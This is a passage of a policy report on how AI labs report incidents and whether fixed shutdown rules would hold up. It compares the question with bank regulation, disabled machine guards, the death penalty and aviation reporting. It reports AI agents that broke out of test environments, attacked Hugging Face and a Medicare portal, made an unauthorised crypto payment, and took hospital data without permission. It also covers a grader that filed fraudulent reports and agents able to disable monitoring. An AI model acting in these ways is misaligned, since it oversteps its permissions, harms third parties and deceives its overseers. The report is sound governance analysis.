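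All three must hold, so the category is narrower than any one of them alone would make it. To use invented figures, if a lawyer put the chances at 60, 80 and 30 percent and treated them as independent, the chance that OpenAI had to report would be about 14 percent. The third element is open to argument, because one could say that agents which leave a closed environment and attack a stranger without their developer noticing are good evidence of increased risk, whatever damage they did this time.

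OpenAI would have been the first to decide that question. From outside, a developer that honestly concluded it had nothing to report would look the same as one that used the definition as an excuse not to report.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, takes it as settled that SB 53 had a gap and reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it. One possible reason is that a company already disclosing its incidents wants its competitors to be required to do the same.

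A wider definition might not have produced an earlier report. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, and OpenAI probably went public within that time. A compulsory report would also have needed little detail. The text of SB 53 on CounselStack requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how OpenAI detected the breach, how hard the test environment was to escape, and whether there had been earlier warnings. A developer could comply with SB 53 without answering any of these questions, and the state would keep the report confidential.

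### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. The Medicare incident is better documented because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
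|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

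OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for up to 54 days. It found the incident by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It wrote to the agency at least 29 days after finding the incident, and the government took another nine days to tell its own leaders.

A deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened only the 29 days after OpenAI discovered the breach, and would not have made OpenAI look for it sooner. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August. The 72-hour deadline in the proposed FRONTIER Act would have required a report by about 15 August.

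The tabled documents do not establish why OpenAI waited four weeks. A review that large may have turned up many incidents at once that each needed checking. The email was fairly candid. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had reached internal files, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. But it sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours.

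Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026)). He later called the incident "completely unacceptable" but accepted that its direct effects were minor (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). It is unclear whether OpenAI missed any legal deadline. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes compulsory reporting as a plan, which suggests that no duty specific to AI companies applied in June.

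The Australian plans could both encourage and discourage reporting. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on a company that did not notify the government quickly. But a government review suggested making it a criminal offence for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. A developer unsure whether its precautions were reasonable might then hesitate to report an incident.

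### What OpenAI chose to publish

On 16 September OpenAI began publishing reports on its models' misbehaviour, starting with six cases, under a voluntary scheme set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for raising such problems internally.

OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, the earliest from January. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four newest incidents all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

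Most of these incidents therefore came before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had detected them at the time, it might have secured its tests before July. The reports came too late to warn anyone about that attack, but they told the public about incidents that outsiders were unlikely to uncover. This is some evidence that a developer will look for and disclose embarrassing incidents even when no law requires it. The evidence is limited because OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny and chose which cases to publish. It also did not face an automatic suspension for each incident it found. Such a penalty might have discouraged it from searching its old runs.

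Some of the delay may come from the AI systems OpenAI uses to check other AI systems. In one June case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The automated grader assessing the model's work did not consistently flag this. On 6 October a different grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. OpenAI published that case within ten days, far faster than the June cases. The company says it now monitors all its evaluation traffic for misbehaviour, which may explain the faster publication.

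### Was OpenAI hiding incidents?

According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told California investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

An incident can go unpublished without being concealed. OpenAI itself supplied the higher figure, although it did so during a formal investigation. California served the company with a subpoena for information on 30 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Some of the unpublished cases may also have been minor or still under investigation.

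The complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, alleging that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputed this, telling Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the state's allegation is true, it would be the clearest case of concealment in this record, but no court has ruled on it.

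The number of possible incidents also depends heavily on what counts as one. OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour in September, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios. No regulator could usefully read a full report on each, so somebody has to decide which are serious, and at present that is mostly the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, says California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and must choose how to sort it.

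### What companies may learn from the lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so Bonta does not have to show that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline.

The complaint depends a good deal on what OpenAI has said about itself. It cites the figure of 80 incidents as a sign that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". It also treats OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face as proof of "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's monitoring. Boone adds that Bonta cited two of the company's publications, one about internal agents that could disable monitoring and one finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

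A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer, because a company that had published nothing would have avoided supplying some of this evidence. But the state also holds OpenAI's alleged secrecy against the company, along with earlier safety assurances that the state calls misleading. Publishing nothing would have left a company more exposed to the charge of secrecy, and the investigation began with an attack that Hugging Face had already made public.

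The fines alone give little reason to hide an incident. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each acknowledged loss of control as one violation by each entity, 80 incidents would cost $400,000, and admitting one more would add $5,000. But a court could count violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, which could matter far more to the company than a fine per incident.

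A judge would decide on all of these remedies, so the lawsuit shows how a discretionary consequence might affect disclosure. In early December the lawsuit was less than three weeks old, and it was too soon to tell whether OpenAI or its competitors would publish less.

### No official count yet

California has not published the number of critical safety incidents reported under SB 53. The first annual report on the incidents the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an official register.

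A low number in that report would be hard to interpret. If even the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the definition, a year with no reports could still have included serious incidents. The number would also leave out incidents that developers had failed to find or had chosen to hide.

Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, as Cal OES explains. Officials might learn of weak controls from these summaries before anyone is hurt. But the summaries are confidential too, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them mentioned the problems that came to light in July.

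The annual figures could eventually help test the prediction about fixed consequences. If California made a suspension automatic for one category of incident, researchers could compare the number of reports before and after. A fall might mean developers had become more careful or that they had stopped reporting. To tell which, researchers would also need evidence that developers do not control, such as incidents that victims discovered themselves.

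## Would automatic shutdown rules be evaded?

A shutdown rule can fail even if the regulator hears about every incident. Someone may still have to decide that the trigger has occurred and then stop the model, and that person could balk at the consequence, as jurors did.

Some emergency systems work without a human decision. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes refineries and chemical plants where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. If the pressure in a tank passes a set limit, the process stops without anyone having to agree that the plant is in danger. An AI developer could install something similar, such as software that cuts off an agent's internet access as soon as it contacts an unapproved address. A law requiring developers to withdraw any model that could help someone build a biological weapon would depend on human judgment.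 People would have to decide whether the test results fitted that description and then order the withdrawal.

In court, a fact-finder such as a jury can refuse to make the finding that triggers a mandatory penalty. An automatic shutdown system has no such fact-finder, but people can still defeat it, usually beforehand, by setting a limit that the process will seldom reach or by switching the system off.

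The shutdown bills in Congress and California's recommendations would leave shutdown decisions to officials, so there is not yet an automatic AI shutdown law that anyone could evade. The best evidence comes from banks, which US regulators must close when their capital runs too low, and from factory machines that stop when a worker opens a guard.

### When most alarms are false

An unreliable shutdown trigger gives even honest people a reason to resist it. Suppose a regulator requires 1,000 checks of AI models, and a serious danger is present in 2 percent of them, or 20. The trigger catches 90 percent of the dangers, so it trips correctly 18 times. It also trips in 5 percent of the 980 safe cases, or 49 times. Only 18 of the 67 trips, about 27 percent, are correct.

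The trigger classifies most cases correctly, but safe cases are so common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. There is a nearly 40 percent chance that the first three alarms would all be false. If each alarm took a model offline for 90 days, developers and officials could soon cite several pointless shutdowns, and perhaps no disaster that the rule had prevented.

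The trigger would look less reliable if models were safer. If danger were present in only 0.2 percent of checks, the trigger would still produce about 50 false alarms but fewer than two real ones, so less than 4 percent of its alarms would be real.

People who want fewer shutdowns can raise the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent but catches only 60 percent of dangers. In the original 1,000 checks, the trigger would trip for 12 real dangers and about 10 false alarms, so more than half of the trips would be real. But it would miss eight dangers instead of two. An outsider could find it hard to tell whether the change was a sensible correction or a way of protecting revenue.

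They can also redefine what the trigger measures, for instance by counting only harmful behaviour that occurs outside tests, or delay the finding by ordering another round of tests while the model stays in use. When 73 percent of a trigger's alarms are false, asking for a second test is reasonable, which makes it a good excuse for delay.

### Closing banks on schedule

American bank regulators once had wide discretion over troubled banks and tended to be lenient. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. The regulators preferred to work informally with these banks. GAO concluded that in 37 cases they could and should have acted more strongly, and it proposed a "tripwire system" that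 would force them to.

Later in 1991, Congress adopted a version of this called *prompt corrective action*. As a bank's capital falls, restrictions take effect automatically, such as requirements to stop paying dividends and limit growth. Once its capital falls to about 2 percent of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to place it under a receiver or conservator. They can take longer only if they and the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, agree and document why.

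Regulators carried out this last step, closing all 117 banks that reached the lowest capital category between January 2006 and March 2010. They closed 105 within 90 days and, using permitted extensions, the other 12 within 129 days, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve.

#### Late losses

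The problem arose earlier, in measuring capital, which depends on the bank's own accounts. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $6 million in capital. If it admits that it will lose $5 million on bad loans, its capital falls to about 1 percent of its assets, and regulators must normally close it. If it expects to lose only $1 million on the same loans, its capital is about 5 percent of its assets, above the 4 percent line for compulsory intervention.

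The Offices of Inspector General found that banks were slow to recognise such losses. Between 2008 and November 2010, 43 percent of FDIC-supervised banks with the second-worst examination rating had to make material corrections to their financial reports, as did 50 percent of those with the worst rating. The corrections generally lowered the bank's reported capital, and examiners prompted more of them than the banks did. Of 108 failed banks, 20 dropped straight from an acceptable capital category to the lowest, so the milder restrictions never had time to work.

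Some of these banks may have been hiding losses to avoid the restrictions, but others were probably wrong about their losses. House prices were collapsing, and many assets had no reliable market price. The audit blames over-optimistic forecasts and the difficulty of valuing assets in a crisis. It does not separate honest optimism from evasion, and a banker whose bank was close to triggering the restrictions would have had an incentive to be optimistic.

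#### Was the rule better than leniency?

The rule did improve on earlier practice. In the 1980s regulators often gave failing banks years to recover. Among banks that failed between 1980 and 1994, median capital one quarter before closure was minus 1.03 percent of assets, so the median bank already owed more than it owned. In the later crisis the median was plus 1.76 percent. Regulators also told the auditors that a clear threshold for closure helped because bankers and state officials could easily understand it.

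Closing banks sooner did not reduce the losses from failures. Losses in the later period were about 25 percent of the failed banks' assets, compared with 21 percent in the earlier period, although the 25 percent figure was a preliminary estimate and the later crash was more sudden. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that every bank that went through the process and failed from 2008 onward cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were comparable to those from failed banks that had not gone through it.

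Examiners usually knew about the problems before the trigger applied. They gave failed banks one of the two worst ratings a median of 275 days before failure, whereas the banks fell below the capital minimum a median of only 107 days before. But GAO found that in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or the automatic restrictions applied. The fixed trigger was late, but relying on officials' judgement would not necessarily have led to earlier action.

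The 1991 law also gave regulators a way to act before a bank's capital fell. They could require a bank with poor practices to submit a plan for correcting them. If the bank did not submit an acceptable plan or carry it out, the regulators had to issue a formal order. All but one of the agencies rarely used this power. Some officials pointed out that using it would leave them no choice about the order, and they preferred tools they considered faster and more flexible. This may be displaced discretion, with officials choosing the procedure that kept their options open, although speed alone could explain the preference.

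The auditors suggested adding fixed triggers for risky practices such as very rapid growth. Regulators worried that banks would quickly find ways around any "bright-line" limit. An AI rule based on a test score could have the same weakness, especially if the developer runs the test.

### Safety guards that workers switch off

Workers sometimes disable the industrial safeguards that protect them. A common safeguard is an *interlock*, which stops a machine when somebody opens its guard. Based on 940 questionnaires from German safety experts, *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) estimated that 14 percent of protective devices in metalworking companies were permanently disabled and 23 percent were temporarily disabled.

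DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a report by Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a later survey of 839 people across many industries, most of them safety professionals, who replied between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 27.2 percent of machines, including 10 percent where the bypass was permanent. Most thought bypassing had become less common over the previous decade. However, the estimate for wood and metal companies alone was 39.6 percent, so it is unclear whether the companies most like those in the earlier study had improved. Both surveys rely on people's impressions, and the later one recruited partly through social media, which may have attracted people who already saw bypassing as a problem.

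Workers disabled safeguards mostly for practical reasons. In the later survey, 63 percent of respondents named finding and clearing faults among the tasks for which workers most often did this, and just over half named setting up or repairing the machine. These tasks often require a worker to watch a moving part closely, which a closed guard can prevent. Lüken and colleagues also found that bypassing safeguards let people work faster and often had no consequences for them. Some tasks were impossible with the safeguard working. Operators rated the extra danger much lower than inspectors did.

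The great majority of the bypassed machines in the earlier study were recently built, according to DGUV, so old equipment was not to blame. The type of safeguard mattered more. In the later survey, 45 percent of respondents said workers often or permanently disabled movable guards, but only 15 percent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

About half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a disabled safeguard, and only 17 percent could rule this out. Where managers tolerated the practice, safeguards were disabled on 33 percent of machines, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. Accidents from disabled safeguards were also about twice as common, at 37 percent against 18 percent. Small companies were more tolerant and may differ in other ways, such as having less suitable machines, so tolerance may not explain the whole gap. EUROGIP's *GERMANY*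 (2022) puts the number of injuries at roughly 10,000 a year.

Engineers could also disable an AI developer's automatic cut-off. Suppose it stops an agent every time the agent tries to open a restricted file, and most of these attempts are harmless. Engineers with a deadline might turn it off for one job and forget to turn it back on. They would have even less reason than a machine operator to be careful, because the danger might be to strangers rather than to themselves. Unlike a drill press, the agent itself might also be able to disable its cut-off.

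Respondents thought nearly three-quarters of machines had their safeguards in place, so these surveys do not show that safeguards are useless. When workers disabled safeguards, they did so to avoid interruptions to work they considered safe, not to show mercy to anyone. The people in the earlier example might come to ignore a trigger with many false alarms for much the same reason.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

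A developer can also promise to stop its own work automatically. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. If it could not adopt them in time, it had to stop its work.

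Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reprints the passage. The 2023 policy also included a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The policy set separate conditions for training and release, although "and/or" on its own would have let the company keep training a model as long as it delayed the release.

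Anthropic wrote the thresholds, decided whether its own models had crossed them and would have borne the cost of a pause. It could also revise the policy. Even so, it did not always decide in its own favour. When it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, according to its announcement of a new version of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

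In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the change extended this to all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its public log of changes. This shows how a developer can make a safeguard easier to meet at about the time it has to meet it, although Anthropic does not give its reason in the log.

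On 10 February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached another threshold, the level of AI research ability that would require a formal case about the risks of misalignment. But it said that ruling out that level involved assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

#### Why the promise went

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. It gave several reasons:

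- The thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it finished.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety.
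- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strongest security standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

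In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Many expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

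Ambiguous test results and competition probably both mattered. Ambiguous results are a problem for any capability threshold, including one written into law, because a regulator would have to rely on the same tests. Competition would matter less under a law that bound every developer, although foreign rivals might escape it.

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That would have been more like a lesser verdict, since the rule would have stayed on paper but lost its effect. Anthropic instead changed the rule openly, as legislatures did when they repealed mandatory death sentences. Unlike those legislators, however, Anthropic itself faced the consequences of the rule it changed.

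The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer may abandon a self-imposed fixed consequence before it becomes burdensome, but weaker evidence of what a developer would do under a law it could not rewrite.

### Would officials shut down a model that many people use?

Regulators closed failing banks promptly, but closing a bank usually does limited harm to its customers. Insurance protects most depositors, and in most cases another bank takes over the failed bank's assets. Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in US history, cost the insurance fund nothing because the FDIC arranged its sale to JPMorgan Chase. A hospital that had built its records system around an AI model might have no comparable replacement if the model were suspended.

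GAO explains that during the same crisis, regulators used emergency powers to help some large banks because they feared that letting them fail would cause heavy losses for creditors and a collapse of confidence. Strict treatment of small banks may therefore be weak evidence of how officials would treat the most widely used AI models.

The regulator in the earlier threshold example needed a probability above 22 percent to find that the trigger had been met, so a 27 percent chance that a trip was real would be just enough. If twice as many people depended on the model, the harm of a wrongful suspension might double to 2 and that of an overlong one to 1, while the harm of leaving a dangerous model running stayed at 4. The threshold would then rise to 2 / (2 + 4 − 1), or 40 percent, and the regulator would leave the model running on the same evidence. A popular model might also do more damage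 if it were dangerous, which would push the threshold back down, but users would notice a suspension at once and might never notice a disaster it had prevented.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department acted at its own discretion, since no rule required a withdrawal once a model crossed a threshold.

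This case shows that officials will sometimes act against a leading company's best products, but not that they would do so under a fixed rule. The models were back after 19 days, whereas a fixed 90-day suspension would have kept them offline until 10 September. An official who expected to settle the matter in three weeks might have hesitated to start a suspension that nobody could shorten. Customers could also switch to older models or other companies, which would be harder if a rule suspended several developers' models at once.

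Having to choose what to switch off could also make officials hesitate. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that an intervention could block a single internet address or disconnect a whole data centre, and that broader measures may cause more disruption. The person able to carry out the order may work for a cloud provider rather than the developer. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers have not made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover or when it would be justified. If a rule fixed the length of a suspension but not its scope, an official who thought the consequence too harsh could comply by disconnecting very little.

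## Which designs keep consequences firm without discouraging reports?

A company has little reason to lobby an official who has no discretion over the penalty. If a finding automatically triggers a 90-day suspension, a developer's lawyers cannot negotiate it down to a week, and an official who hopes to work in the industry later cannot shorten it as a favour. Lobbyists can still press legislators to weaken the rule, but they have to do so before anyone knows which company it will penalise.

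A fixed consequence is also easier to believe in advance. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that does not want houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never build flood defences there, but once the houses are up, protecting them makes sense, so it builds the defences. People who foresee this build houses there. A regulator with discretion over AI models could face the same problem. Once enough hospitals depend on a model, suspending it may do more harm than leaving it running, even if the regulator had promised to suspend it. A developer that foresees this has a reason to win customers quickly and fix faults later. A rule that nobody can waive would remove that reason.

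Fixed rules also promise to treat like cases alike, which officials and juries with discretion may fail to do.

### What discretion cost in Georgia

On the day it struck down mandatory death sentences in *Woodson*, the US Supreme Court upheld Georgia's system of guided discretion in *Gregg*. Eleven years later, in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), it considered evidence of how Georgia's juries and prosecutors had used their discretion. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was on death row for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study by David Baldus and two colleagues of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The Court's opinion gives these figures:

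| Defendant and victim | Defendants sentenced to death | Cases in which prosecutors sought death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 22% | 70% |
| White defendant, white victim | 8% | 32% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 1% | 15% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 3% | 19% |

Differences between the crimes could explain some of these gaps. But after Baldus allowed for 39 non-racial factors, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court assumed the study was sound but held, by five votes to four, that it did not prove anyone had deliberately discriminated against McCleskey.

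The study is strong evidence that discretion causes harm, but weaker evidence that a mandatory penalty would have prevented it. Georgia's law set standards for how juries chose a sentence but not for when prosecutors sought death, and the racial pattern appears in the prosecutors' decisions too. Under a mandatory death penalty, prosecutors could still have chosen which killings to charge as capital murder. An AI regulator that decides which incidents to investigate could also favour some companies, even if every finding carried a fixed consequence.

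### Separating the finding from the sentence

As described in *Gregg*, Georgia's law let a jury convict a murderer without having to sentence him to death. The jury first decided whether he was guilty. If it convicted him, the court held a second hearing with further evidence about the crime and the defendant. The jury could then impose death only if it found beyond reasonable doubt at least one of ten statutory aggravating circumstances, such as killing for money, and named it in writing. Even then it could choose life imprisonment. Georgia's supreme court reviewed every death sentence and compared it with the sentences in similar cases. It had already set aside Troy Gregg's death sentences for armed robbery, partly because juries in the state rarely imposed death for that crime.

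A juror who thought a killer guilty but undeserving of death could now answer both questions truthfully, which the *Hesper* jurors could not do.

An AI law could go further and give the two questions to different bodies, much as American aviation does. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and determines their probable cause, but it cannot fine an airline or ground a fleet. Those decisions belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to fight its conclusions.

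In the hospital example, the first body would establish whether the model had helped with the break-in, how the fault arose, and when the developer learned of it. A second body would choose the consequence under published criteria. It might have to find serious harm or a substantial risk of repetition before suspending the model, and then weigh how quickly the developer reported the incident and fixed the fault. It would publish its reasons and compare each case with earlier ones, as Georgia's supreme court did. The criteria would also have to cover which incidents officials pursue and which they settle, to avoid the gap that Baldus exposed.

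The separation may not insulate the first body completely. Investigators may soften their findings if they can roughly predict the consequences from the second body's criteria, and may distrust that body if they can't. In Kaplan and Krupa's experiment, students were least willing to convict when they thought the case was real and someone else controlled a severe punishment. Publishing the second body's decisions, including the lenient ones, might help investigators trust it. Two proceedings also take longer than one, so somebody would need the power to restrict a dangerous model in the meantime.

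### Graded consequences

A regulator whose only options are doing nothing and imposing a 90-day suspension may do nothing about an incident that deserves a warning. With several levels of consequence, the regulator can record the incident and respond in proportion to it. In Kaplan and Simon's experiment, far fewer students acquitted when they could choose a milder verdict.

Probation officers in Honolulu often let missed appointments and failed drug tests accumulate, because the main response available was to revoke probation, which could mean years in prison. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm began a programme called HOPE, in which every violation brought a few days in jail almost at once. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, randomly assigned 493 people to HOPE or ordinary probation. After a year, 21 percent of the HOPE group had been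 arrested for a new crime, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation.

HOPE, whose penalty was close to fixed, suggests that officials will apply an automatic consequence if it is mild. However, the programme also tested people for drugs more often and responded faster. Its results were also not replicated well in a later experiment at four sites on the American mainland, which found no significant overall reduction in arrests.

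Grading penalties also reduces what a company gains by distorting the facts. If a finding costs a developer either nothing or $200 million, moving an incident below the threshold saves $200 million. If the penalty rises in four steps of $50 million each, moving the incident down one step saves $50 million. The developer could try to move it down all four steps, but that would take a larger distortion, which is harder to hide. However, each step adds another boundary for companies to dispute, and they will dispute every one.

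The FRONTIER Act could let the Under Secretary warn or briefly suspend a verifier for a single bad assessment instead of revoking its licence.

Legislators can also match the reporting duty to the burden of reporting. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law can cover many more kinds of event when reports are easy to make, and keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. A developer might send a simple notice while it is still containing an incident and a full account afterwards. This would ease a problem with current state laws, under which a developer may have to work out whether a model was deceptive before it knows whether to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are supposed to supply that kind of information.

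### Safe harbours

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same mistake weeks earlier and had told their own airline, but no system passed the warning to other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, began collecting the reports instead.

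NASA removes names and other identifying details from reports to this Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA separately promises not to fine a person who reported or suspend their licence, on conditions set out in its advisory circular on the system:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
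- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule. It waives only the punishment, so the pilot's record stays accurate. Excluding accidents from the waiver loses little information, because investigators will hear about a crash whether or not the pilot files a report. The waiver covers near misses that only the crew may know about. A developer's logs similarly record incidents that only the developer may know about.

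Pilots and other aviation workers have filed well over a million reports. Nobody can say how many they would have filed without the promise of protection from punishment, but the jump in Danish air traffic controllers' reports after 2001 also suggests that such protection matters. Because people choose whether to report, the totals do not measure how often a problem occurs.

#### What would not carry over to AI

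Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of an incident might identify the developer even with its name removed. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. This would help, but combined reports leave out detail that investigators may need.

The five-year condition would fail quickly too. A pilot might never break a rule twice in that time, but OpenAI told California of more than 80 losses of control during testing. A safe harbour for developers would have to withdraw protection when a company repeats a fault it had promised to fix, rather than when it has any second incident.

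A regulator's promise also does not bind other authorities. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on other laws, so a safe harbour written only into SB 53 would not necessarily have stopped it. A safe harbour might give developers little protection if the attorney general, other states and private plaintiffs could still use the reports it covers.

Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. An AI equivalent could take confidential reports from individual engineers as well as from companies, so that the authorities could learn of an incident even if management didn't want to report it.

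A reward could supplement the promise of leniency. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers who contribute safety information should receive what others contribute. Commercially sensitive details of how a developer trains its models would go only to governments. Access to others' information would give a developer a reason to report without excusing anything it did. It would probably attract smaller developers more than the leading one, which may think it has the least to learn.

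### Independent detection

A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting, and independent detection adds a further incentive by making it riskier to hide an incident. In the earlier example of a $200 million suspension, a regulator that discovered one hidden incident in five needed an extra $800 million penalty for concealment to make reporting financially worthwhile. If it discovered half of them, the necessary penalty would fall to $200 million, and at four in five it would be $50 million. Better detection therefore lets a legislature keep the suspension firm without enormous penalties.

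#### Embedded assessors

*Embedded assessors* are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

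The arrangements differ in what the assessors can see and publish. The terms below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

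| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
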